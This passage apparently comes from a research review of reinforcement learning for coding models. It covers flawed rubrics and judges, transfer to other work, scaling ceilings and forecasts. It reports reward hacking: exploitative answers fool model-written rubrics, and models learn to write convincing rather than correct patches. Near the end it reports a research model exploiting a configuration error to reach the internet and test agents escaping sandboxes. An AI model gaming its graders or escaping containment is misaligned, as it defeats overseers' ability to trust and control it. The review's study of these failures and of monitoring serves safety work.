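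*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another weakness of rubrics. When points are added up, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for fixing the crash and 1 point for each of six style criteria. A patch that meets all six style criteria but leaves the crash scores 0.6, while a patch that fixes the crash and meets only one of them scores 0.5. Requiring the critical criterion before awarding any other points solves this, just as T × J does for tests.

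Models also write flawed rubrics. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence, and asked them to write rubrics for grading the answers. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials of preventing infection, and one model wrote a rubric that treated this gap as a probability of 0.0%. An answer written to exploit the rubric gave that figure and scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

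Across 150 such tasks, exploitative answers succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. On one set of 45 especially difficult tasks, changing only the model setup that decided whether an answer was dishonest moved the rate from 33.3% to 75.6%. The attacker could read the rubric, no model was trained on the scores, and none of the tasks involved code. The figures therefore show that the weakness exists, but they don't measure how often a coding model would find it during RL.

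They can't be compared directly with the 30% of training tasks on which Liu and colleagues got a wrong patch past the tests, because the tasks and attackers were different. The kinds of error are easier to compare:

| | Tests | Learned judge or rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accepts | Code that fails only in cases nobody tested | Code that looks thorough or comes with a confident explanation |
| Wrongly rejects | A valid fix that differs from the gold patch in details the tests require | A valid fix that looks unusual or is in an unexpected place |
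| If repeated on the same patch | Usually gives the same result | May give a different score |
| How far a loophole reaches | Often one task | Potentially every task the judge scores |

The last difference matters most for RL, because training reinforces shortcuts fastest when they work on many tasks. A judge that accepts an agent's claims about edge cases on one task may accept them on every task. Judges are therefore likely to be more dangerous than tests with a similar error rate, although none of these experiments measures that for code.

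Developers can monitor the problem with a second judge that plays no part in the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's scores rise faster than the second judge's, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. Both judges could share a bias, so developers of coding models should also use new tests and occasional human reviews.

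### Where a combination beats tests alone

The evidence is strongest for using a judge to choose among patches that tests can't separate. R2E-Gym's hybrid of tests and a judge solved over 7 percentage points more problems than tests alone, while adding a judge to RL raised scores by only 2.4 to 3.0 points. Choosing patches is also safer than using a judge in RL, because a mistake affects only one answer and doesn't change the model.

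In training, a judge is most likely to help when many groups of rollouts tie on the tests, provided that it is accurate on the current model's rollouts and working patches always rank above failing ones. A judge can also remove the reward from rollouts that show clear signs of cheating, which judges detected well in *EvilGenie*. For tasks without tests, a model trained to write tests looks like a better first choice than a judge, because developers can check its tests against known correct and incorrect patches.

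A judge mostly adds noise when the tests are good and the group already contains both passes and failures. Suppose two of eight patches pass, and the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.2 and each failure 0.5. With a weight of 0.7 on the tests and 0.3 on the judge, the two working patches get advantages of +2.04 and +1.37, instead of the +1.73 each would get from the tests alone. This difference teaches the model to write better code if the judge's scores reflect the quality of the patches, but it teaches the model to write confident summaries if those are what raised the score.

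The most useful missing experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with tests alone and one with tests and a quality rubric, and have maintainers review passing patches from both without knowing which model wrote each one. That would show whether a judge can reduce the number of working patches that maintainers reject.

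## Do the gains carry over to work other than coding?

Judges and rubrics let developers train models on work that tests can't score. Training on code might also make models better at such work, an effect researchers call transfer. So far, RL on code has improved scores on coding benchmarks unlike the training tasks, and has sometimes raised mathematics scores by a few points. There is little direct evidence about agent work outside programming, such as web research or office tasks.

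Each of these kinds of work is less like the training tasks than the one before. If Toby Ord is right that RL mainly improves what a model practises, the gains should shrink as the work becomes less similar.

### Other coding benchmarks and harnesses

Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks from Surge AI, the company they work for, which sells training data. In 1,000 of the tasks, the model had to change a real repository. The other 700 were command-line jobs. Hidden checks graded the result, and the reward for a repository task was:

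R = target checks passed / all target checks, or 0 if any pass-to-pass test fails

A patch that passed 3 of 12 target checks scored 0.25, but one that passed all 12 and broke an existing test scored 0. A patch that changed nothing also scored 0, however many pass-to-pass tests the task had.

The researchers tested the model on six benchmarks, four of which came out after they had collected the training tasks:

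| Benchmark | Difference from the training tasks | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Same kind of task | 60.1% | 64.8% | +4.7 | −0.2 to +9.7 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% | +12.4 | −0.2 to +24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Unfamiliar harness | 67.4% | 82.0% | +14.6 | +1.8 to +26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, internet access | 1.4% | 12.1% | +10.7 | +2.5 to +20.8 |
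| Terminal-Bench 4 | Harder tasks, internet access | 0.0% | 7.6% | +7.6 | +0.6 to +16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting hours, unfamiliar harness | 5.0% | 25.0% | +20.0 | −3.2 to +42.3 |

Three of the ranges include zero, so chance could explain any one of those gains. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so there are five independent sets of tasks. Pooling these gives an average gain of 7.0 points, with a 95% range of 3.0 to 11.0. If the training had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons (p = 0.0007). For the three independent sets released after the training data was complete, p is 0.004. The model almost certainly improved at coding in general, although the evidence comes from a single training run.

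The evidence for transfer to an unfamiliar harness is weaker. On SWE-Marathon, the model went from solving 1 task to 5, out of only 20. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score before RL came from another organisation, and such scores can differ from a team's own. For example, the untrained model scored 31.0% on DeepSWE's public leaderboard but 26.5% when Mehta and colleagues ran it in the same harness. In the Nemotron study by Mehta and Chen, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by only 1.6 points in an unfamiliar harness, compared with 6.3 in a harness used in training.

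Mehta and colleagues also read pairs of attempts to find out what had changed. The untrained model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the target tests. The researchers describe four recurring faults. The model dropped requirements. In a task with 20 requirements, for example, it put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. It tested only cases that its code already handled. It broke things that the task description told it to preserve, for example by deleting two components of a website to stop the page layout from shifting. It also checked its work against its own mistaken assumptions. In one task, it treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional and then built its test data the same way.

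After RL, the model avoided these faults on the same tasks. For the physics problem, it chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as an independent check. But these examples all come from tasks that the model failed before RL and solved afterwards, so they were bound to show an improvement. The researchers don't report whether the faults became rarer across all tasks.

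### Reasoning without code

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only on software issues, then tested it on other subjects. It ran no code during training. The model received an issue and the full text of the relevant files, then wrote its edits. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. Any other answer received a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the gold patch. A standard Python function calculated this score as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. For example, if both patches have 200 characters and 150 match, the score is 0.75. A near-copy with a fatal mistake can therefore score higher than a correct repair written differently.

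The researchers also trained a copy of the model by SFT, using worked solutions based on the same issues, together with general coding and conversation data:

| Test | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (using software libraries) | 28.4% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 61.9% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
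| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

Most of the 10.5-point gain on MATH came from formatting rather than transfer from software to mathematics. That figure comes from strict scoring, which accepts only answers introduced in a specified way. When Wei and colleagues also accepted another common format, the gain fell to 2.8 points. The gain on MMLU was only 0.3 points.

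Formatting also affects their conclusion that SFT made the model worse on average outside its training task. Across the five subject areas they tested, the SFT model lost an average of 1.3 points when MATH was marked strictly but gained 0.7 when it was marked leniently. RL still did better than SFT on every test, though the two models were trained on different data. Because the reward was textual similarity, the result supports transfer from RL on code but is not evidence about execution feedback.

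In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a program's output without running it. The model divides the program into blocks and states the value of each variable after each block. The training system compares these values with those recorded when the program ran. To prevent lucky guesses from earning a large reward, blocks after the first mistake earn nothing. If a program has three equally weighted blocks and the model gets the second wrong, it earns 0.67 out of a possible 4, even if its final answer is right.

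The resulting model gained an average of 5.33 points on mathematics benchmarks without training on mathematics. But Qin and colleagues had first used SFT to teach it to imitate traces from Qwen3-32B, a larger model, so some of the gain could have come from distillation rather than RL.

### Does mathematics help code as much as code helps mathematics?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared training on six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which here means predicting a program's inputs or outputs. For each field, they used RL to train a separate copy of a Qwen2.5 base model on 3,000 problems. They trained another copy on all 18,000 problems. The pattern was similar for the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models.

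Scores in mathematics, code and science rose when the model trained on other fields, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose much less unless the model trained on those fields directly. Training on another field also raised scores on short programming exercises and easier mathematics much more than on two harder tests, LiveCodeBench and the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Training on either code or mathematics therefore seems to help with the other in a similar way, mainly on easier problems.

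In the same study, a 7B model trained only on mathematics scored 82.3% on the HumanEval coding test, about the same as a 7B model trained on all six fields (82.6%). On LiveCodeBench, the mathematics model scored only 11.1%, compared with 16.5%. The comparison is rough because the amount of training and the test settings differed. How a model is trained on mathematics also matters, since two models that other groups trained mainly on mathematics from the same 7B base scored only 67.4% and 58.1% on HumanEval.

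Gains in the opposite direction, from code to mathematics, have been small or absent. SWE-RL added 2.8 points on mathematics with lenient marking. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. It scored 87.4% on AIME 2026 after the RL stage for reasoning, and 86.7% after six more stages, two of which were RL on code. The other four stages may also have affected the score, and the reasoning stage may already have produced most of the gains that coding practice could have. These experiments used different models and tests, so they do not establish that transfer is stronger in one direction.

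### Agent work without programming

A clear test of this transfer would be to train a model on code alone and measure its search, office or computer-use skills before and after. Few experiments come close to this. In their Nemotron study, Mehta and Chen trained five copies of one model, each on a different kind of task, but tested the coding copy only on coding.

According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), large-scale RL for coding agents also improved a Xiaomi model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. But the training mixture included web development and general tool use as well as debugging and command-line work. Some of the other agent tasks may therefore have resembled the training tasks, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of training on code.

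Later stages of Rufus-Air's training cover general tool use, coding-agent work and search, in that order. Chang and colleagues report search scores from after the coding-agent stage but not before it, so their results don't show whether that stage improved search. They also report scores on two tests of general tool use, taken after the tool-use stage and at the end of training. One rose from 42.8% to 45.3%, and the other, which simulates customer service for a shop, rose from 83.8% to 85.3%. The model trained on coding, search and human preferences between those measurements, so any of the three could have caused the gains.

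There is better evidence for transfer between other kinds of agent work. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier Surge AI work in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. In the Nemotron study, the copy trained to answer questions about PDF documents gained 8.0 percentage points over the original model on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office automation tasks, although it had never practised with the kind of tools they require. The copy trained on office tools gained 12.7 points.

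These results make transfer from code to office work plausible, but transfer in the reverse direction could be weaker. A coding agent practises where it can run its work and read the errors. An office agent may get no error message when it sends the wrong invoice, so a habit of relying on such messages would not help much.

### What might the model have learned?

Mehta and colleagues believe their model learned "a way of finishing work", such as covering every requirement and testing the result independently. Habits like these should help with any task where a model can check its own work. This would explain why Kimi improved on projects far longer than its training tasks. But like the training tasks, every task in their evaluation was a technical job with a detailed specification, so their results don't show whether the habits also appear in other work.

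Longer reasoning is another possible cause. Wei and colleagues found that after SWE-RL their model reconsidered its assumptions and tried alternative approaches, even on mathematics. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, training on code made answers shorter, while training on mathematics and science made them longer. Kimi's median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell after RL, from 150 to 98. The model therefore did not improve just by taking more actions, though it may have reasoned for longer between them.

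A model can also improve by becoming familiar with formats and tools. The difference between strict and lenient marking in SWE-RL shows this directly. RL raised the share of the Llama model's code edits that had the required format from 12.2% to 95.6%. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) breaks coding tasks into shared steps, such as exploring a repository, running existing code and writing a solution, and argues that training should cover all the tools an agent will need. On this view, transfer depends less on the subject than on how many steps and tools two tasks share.

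The Nemotron study supports this explanation for work outside coding. One copy practised reading charts with Python and an image-cropping tool. Training raised its score on a chart benchmark by 11.2 points when it could use these tools, but by only 0.2 points when it couldn't. It had evidently learned to measure charts with the tools but had hardly improved at reading them unaided. A coding agent may likewise gain little on an office task if it can't use a command line.

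Cheng and colleagues propose that RL brings out skills the model already acquired in pretraining. The base models were pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, which would explain why almost any RL improved their performance in those fields. Logic puzzles and table questions were less common in the pretraining text, so the models needed direct training on them. The researchers infer this from what is known about the models' training and did not test it by varying the pretraining.

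Their models came from the Qwen2.5 family, whose mathematics scores can rise substantially even when the rewards are random. Some of the apparent transfer to mathematics could therefore come from doing any RL at all, rather than from learning something from code. The missing comparison is a copy trained on the same code problems with random rewards.

The explanations are compatible, and which ones matter probably depends on how much the new task differs from the training tasks. Better formatting and existing skills could account for most of the small gains in mathematics. For coding agents, the near-misses suggest that more careful work matters too. The Nemotron model gained less on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in an unfamiliar harness, which suggests that familiarity also contributes.

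### When training harms other work

RL can also make a model worse at tasks outside its training, which researchers call negative transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained one 7B model on a full range of mathematics problems and another mainly on hard ones:

| Test | All difficulties | Mainly hard problems | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard mathematics) | 15.8% | 21.7% | +5.9 |
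| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | 75.8% | 78.6% | +2.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.3% | 73.1% | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programs) | 11.1% | 10.7% | −0.4 |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 56.5% | 53.5% | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (harder questions about tables) | 32.0% | 35.5% | +3.5 |

Training on the hard problems gave better results in mathematics but much worse results on short programs. The table understates the eventual damage because it reports each model's best results within 200 training steps, and the HumanEval score of the model trained on hard problems fell sharply after about 100. Developers often remove easy tasks from coding training too, which could speed up learning in coding but weaken simple skills in other fields.

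Later training can also undo gains in coding. In the Rufus-Air pipeline, the coding-agent stage raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 65.6% to 67.8%, but it fell back to 65.6% after the search and human-preference stages. Over those same two stages, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score rose from 40.2% to 42.7%. Changes this small could be due to chance, but they show why developers need to retest earlier skills after each stage.

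A higher success rate can also hide new mistakes. The Nemotron copy trained on documents completed more office tasks, but the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. In the copy trained on office tools, that share fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. The reward for office tools penalised forbidden changes, while the reward for documents covered only the answers. The document-trained copy may have learned to look for information more thoroughly without learning when not to act. Coding agents could have a similar problem, since deleting a file in a sandbox does no lasting harm. Models can also carry a habit of exploiting tests into other tasks.

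Training on several fields together can avoid some of these losses. Cheng and colleagues' mixed model did about as well in each field as the model trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. For each field, the mixed model trained on as many problems as the specialised model did, plus 15,000 from the other fields. The result therefore shows that the fields interfered little with each other, but not that mixing is the best use of a fixed amount of training.

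## Will progress from this training continue or level off?

Gains from RL on one model and one set of tasks level off, and researchers can often predict where. Further progress then depends on changing the model, the training recipe or the tasks. Developers have managed this so far. The evidence from late 2026 does not show a general plateau in coding, but it is unclear from that evidence whether models are improving as quickly at work that is hard to test.

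### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores rise during RL. They fitted this curve to each training run:

R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation used so far. R_C is the average pass rate at that point on problems kept out of training, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

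Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its midpoint after 5,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Multiple of C_mid | Share of attainable gain if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 1 | Share of attainable gain if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1/4 | 20% | 28% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 80% | 52% | 94% |
| 80,000 | 16 | 94% | 58% | 99.6% |

With an exponent of 1, the first 5,000 GPU-hours add 20 percentage points and the last 60,000 add fewer than 6.

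Khatri and colleagues tested the curve on a model with 8 billion parameters, using a recipe called ScaleRL that they assembled from existing methods. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000. The later results closely matched the prediction. Based on three repeated runs, they judged that the estimated ceiling could be off by about 2 percentage points.

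The formula holds only for a "fixed model and training data". Most of the experiments involved training repeatedly on about 53,000 mathematics problems. One run trained on both mathematics and code and produced similar curves for each, but the study did not cover agents working in repositories.

Some of the levelling off also comes from the measure, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) used a measure without a maximum. The researchers trained small networks, not language models, to play two games, and compared the networks' results to give each network an Elo rating, as in chess. The rating rose by about 220 to 240 points for every tenfold increase in computation, and the trend predicted results with up to 100 times as much computation. The games' ordinary scores were much harder to extrapolate.

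Even so, Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such laws in every environment. In one game, the best model size did not always grow with the computation available. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* also describes scaling laws for RL as messier than those for pretraining and more specific to each experiment. ScaleRL's curve is therefore useful for predicting when a single run will level off, but not for predicting the future of AI coding as a whole.

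### What raises the ceiling

The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a substantially higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with one-sixth as much RL computation. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final score, and larger batches had a similar effect. Khatri and colleagues did not vary pretraining, but Cursor's comparison of three versions of a Qwen model suggests that better pretraining also raises scores after RL.

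Better training recipes can also raise the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. But a developer can fix a particular fault only once, and the gains from different fixes overlap, so they can't simply be added together. When the researchers removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling usually changed little. Even the precision fix hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place.

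New training data is a more lasting source of gains. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of adding it: more environments, more tasks, and more rollouts per task. An environment here is a setting with its own tools, rules and grader, such as a repository with a way to run its tests. They fitted this formula to each:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

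L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so a lower value is better. D is the number of environments, tasks or rollouts per task, and K is a constant. L∞ is the part of L that remains however much of that data the developer adds. A larger exponent α means that the rest of L shrinks faster. For software tasks and an 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| What the developer adds | α | Effect of doubling it on the reducible part of L |
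|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.39 | 24% lower |
| Tasks | 0.24 | 15% lower |
| Rollouts per task | 0.10 | 7% lower |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of work. In software, most of the benefit came from new repositories. With 64 environments in total, training on 64 variants of one repository led to an 18.0% success rate on unfamiliar repositories, compared with 26.1% for training on eight variants of each of eight repositories. When there were few environments, adding tasks gave almost no benefit. Inserting thousands of bugs into the same few projects may therefore be a poor substitute for finding new projects.

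The largest model in the study by He and colleagues had only 14 billion parameters, and the main pool of software environments covered 11 repositories. They claim only that the order is reliable, not the exact exponents. They also tested their recommended mix in a new run with a larger budget, using mathematics and short code. The model trained with that mix scored 51.3%, while one trained with almost the whole budget spent on rollouts scored 42.9%.

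### Will developers run out of good tasks?

A model learns nothing from tasks it always passes, so a better model needs harder ones. Liu and colleagues' audit showed that hard tasks with sound tests are scarce. Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should spend much more on each task.

The main reply is that models can make new tasks, as they did for CodeMidas and FrogNano. As models improve, they may also get better at building environments and checking tests.

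Model-made data is usually worth less than real data, though. He and colleagues estimated how much less when a training set contained equal amounts of each. They also estimated how far model-made data could outnumber real data before success fell 5% below the result from real data alone:

| Model-made data | Example method | Value compared with real data | Model-made to real, when results fall 5% | Cost of each item |
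|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | AWM | 71% | 9.4 to 1 | $4.10 |
| Tasks | AutoPlay | 54% | 3.1 to 1 | $0.18 |
| Rollouts | Self-play | 31% | 1.2 to 1 | $0.02 |

On these figures, 100 real environments plus 100 model-made ones are about as useful as 171 real ones. He and colleagues think environments lose the least value when a model makes them because an interpreter runs their code and exposes many mistakes. When a model generates its own rollouts, nothing outside the model corrects its biases.

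In self-play, a model learns by competing or working with copies of itself. The low value in the table comes from a method that mainly produces more rollouts. In coding, one copy could instead insert bugs for another to repair, so that each round creates a new task that tests can check. This could supply tasks of suitable difficulty indefinitely, but both copies would still depend on the project's tests, and they could end up producing unrealistic bugs. Self-play would also add little variety unless developers kept adding projects.

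According to a calculation by He and colleagues, new repositories are the best purchase until they cost about $40 each. The researchers suspect that a repository with a working grader often costs more. So the supply is unlikely to run out suddenly, but the most useful additions may become more expensive.

### Longer tasks and forgetting

Longer tasks also reduce the number of test results that a given amount of computation produces. If rollouts become ten times as long, that number falls to roughly a tenth, which strengthens Toby Ord's argument that RL provides very little information for the computation it uses.

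Developers have so far compensated by using much more computation. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining computation. They also report that RL computation rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar rise from Grok 3 to Grok 4. From R1-Zero's level, RL could grow about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. After that, it could grow only if total computation grew or pretraining's share shrank. Some of the recent growth may therefore be a one-time catch-up with pretraining.

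Developers can offset part of this cost by getting more training from each rollout, as Li and colleagues did with their replay method. Models may also learn to work in fewer steps, as Kimi K2.7 Code did.

Long training runs can also fail when a model forgets tasks it has mastered. ScaleRL stops training on a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time, on the assumption that it will stay easy, and this raised the model's performance ceiling. The assumption failed for Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, which forgot some of the tasks dropped from its training.

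Two studies suggest that forgetting is a manageable engineering problem. Liu and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model retained the tasks it had mastered, and Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL stayed stable for 7,400 training steps. Khatri and colleagues also found that with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks could stop rising while scores on problems like the training tasks kept improving. Larger batches prevented this. Developers could miss forgetting if they check only tasks similar to those in training.

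### Learning without changing the weights

Agents can also improve during a task without further training. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures this on 134 long tasks in software, science, mathematics and other fields. Each agent works for at least 12 hours, tests its ideas and submits versions to a hidden grader that returns feedback. The average score follows almost the same curve as ScaleRL:

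S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the best score reached after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of S_max, and β sets the steepness. Improvement comes from the notes, code and test results the agent accumulates, while the model's weights stay fixed.

The curve fits the average across tasks closely (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). Progress on a single task is much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Some other S-shaped curves fit the average nearly as well, so the data show that progress slows, but not exactly where it would stop.

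The ByteDance team also reports that the speed of this learning has doubled about every three months in leading models released since September 2025. If β were 1 and the time to the midpoint fell from six hours to three, an agent would reach 80% of its ceiling instead of 67% after 12 hours. Better training may have caused some of this improvement, but *EdgeBench* does not measure how much. Its results suggest that agents could become more useful on long tasks even if their first attempts improved more slowly, provided they get good feedback while they work.

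### Goals that tests miss

Another argument for levelling off is that the remaining problems in software are hard to test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says agents still struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated requirements and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has direct experience of these failures and a commercial interest in how people measure them.

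Naam makes a broader version of this argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to score them, while real work is messier. According to his analysis, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied.

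One response is to use stronger graders. FrontierCode's criteria come from maintainers of open-source projects, and a solution scores zero if it fails any criterion they consider essential. A developer could use a similar grader as a training reward. Liu and colleagues' experiment with stronger tests suggests that better grading can improve a model. But RL will also reinforce flawed solutions that the new grader accepts, and some wrong patches pass even the repaired SWE-bench Pro tests.

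Developers can also train on signals from real use, such as whether a programmer keeps a change or later has to undo it. These signals would reflect goals that nobody wrote into a test. But Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that when OpenAI relied more on one-click feedback in ChatGPT, the feedback increased use of the product and helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. Altman nevertheless called for "better use of user signals" in December 2025. Programmers can run code before they approve it, which should make their feedback more reliable, but a model could still learn to write patches that look convincing to a hurried reviewer.

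### What the newest results show

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. This does not show that progress in coding has begun to level off, since Fable 5.1 was also a new model.

The ranking also depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model state of the art in software engineering, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found in independent tests that it led on Terminal-Bench v4.0. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives its score on FrontierSWE v2 as 69.9%, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for Astra. A gain of 13.6 points between successive versions is evidence against a plateau,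 although a single benchmark can exaggerate a trend.

Harder benchmarks still leave a lot of room. Cognition's new version has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous one, and its scores combine several criteria, so they are not the share of tasks solved:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
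| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

The five models scored within 8 points of one another on the old version, but their scores span 21 points on the new one, so similar scores on an older benchmark can hide large differences. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) also found much room for improvement on private company code, where the best agent, Fable 5.1, succeeded 38.8% of the time. The test has only ten tasks, too few to measure a trend.

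Evidence from actual software work is less complete. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. The increase suggests that AI helped with substantial work, but wider use of the tools could have contributed to it along with better models.

### Conflicting forecasts

The most optimistic recent evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with AI research, and found no strong diminishing returns. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.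 Mowshowitz thinks AI could take over the whole process of improving AI within a year.

Naam concludes almost the opposite, partly because he uses different evidence. METR's estimate draws on a general capabilities index and includes unreleased Anthropic models. Naam relies on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and says Anthropic has not released comparable data. Benchmark scores could be accelerating while the ability to finish messy projects grows more slowly. Neither account isolates the effect of RL on code.

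Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes a position between them. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years, which would make AI experiments much easier. But he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a warning from Stanford's long-running AI100 study that scaling is hitting limits. That claim concerns AI scaling as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about rewards from tests.

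AI models seem more likely to keep improving at testable coding work over the next year than to plateau. The newest models are still improving, hard benchmarks have room for higher scores, and developers can still add training environments and train larger models. Lambert's distinction seems plausible because rewards from tests should help most with engineering that a computer can check. Continued gains are less certain in design, judgement and work with unclear goals, where Naam's evidence is a reason to expect slower progress. Better environments helped produce past gains, so developers may need to keep improving them just to maintain the current pace.

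### Safety can limit training too

In 2026, security problems slowed RL before any performance ceiling did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned RL run on hold. These decisions followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", although some research continued.

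OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed RL on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI's test agents found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the company barred internet access during training of its frontier models. The ban makes cheating and escape harder but could also make some realistic tasks impossible to practise.

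The pauses were short, but the new safeguards continue to use computation. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the inference computation (the computation used to run models) that it covers. If the same increase applied to all the computation in an RL run, a fixed computing budget would allow only 83% as much training. In the example with an exponent of 1, a run planned for four times the midpoint would then reach 77% of its attainable gain instead of 80%.

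This interruption affects the speed of progress much more than its ceiling. A longer halt could matter far more, and OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping development of systems it can't adequately safeguard. More capable coding agents are also better at finding weaknesses in their sandboxes, so successful training could make such interruptions more common.

### What would count as a plateau

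A flat curve in one training run is not enough to show that progress has leveled off, because a larger model or new environments may allow further gains. A flat score on an old benchmark is not enough either. If a tenth of the tasks reject every correct solution, no agent can score above 90% without cheating.

Evidence of a plateau would be stronger if successive models improved little on several new, private benchmarks despite much more RL, better pretraining and a wider range of environments. The benchmarks would need audited tests and plenty of unsolved tasks, and evaluators would need to keep the harness and the budget for each attempt the same. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, two models that both score around 50% can differ by about 6 points through chance alone, so a year of small gains from several developers would be much more convincing than one disappointing release.

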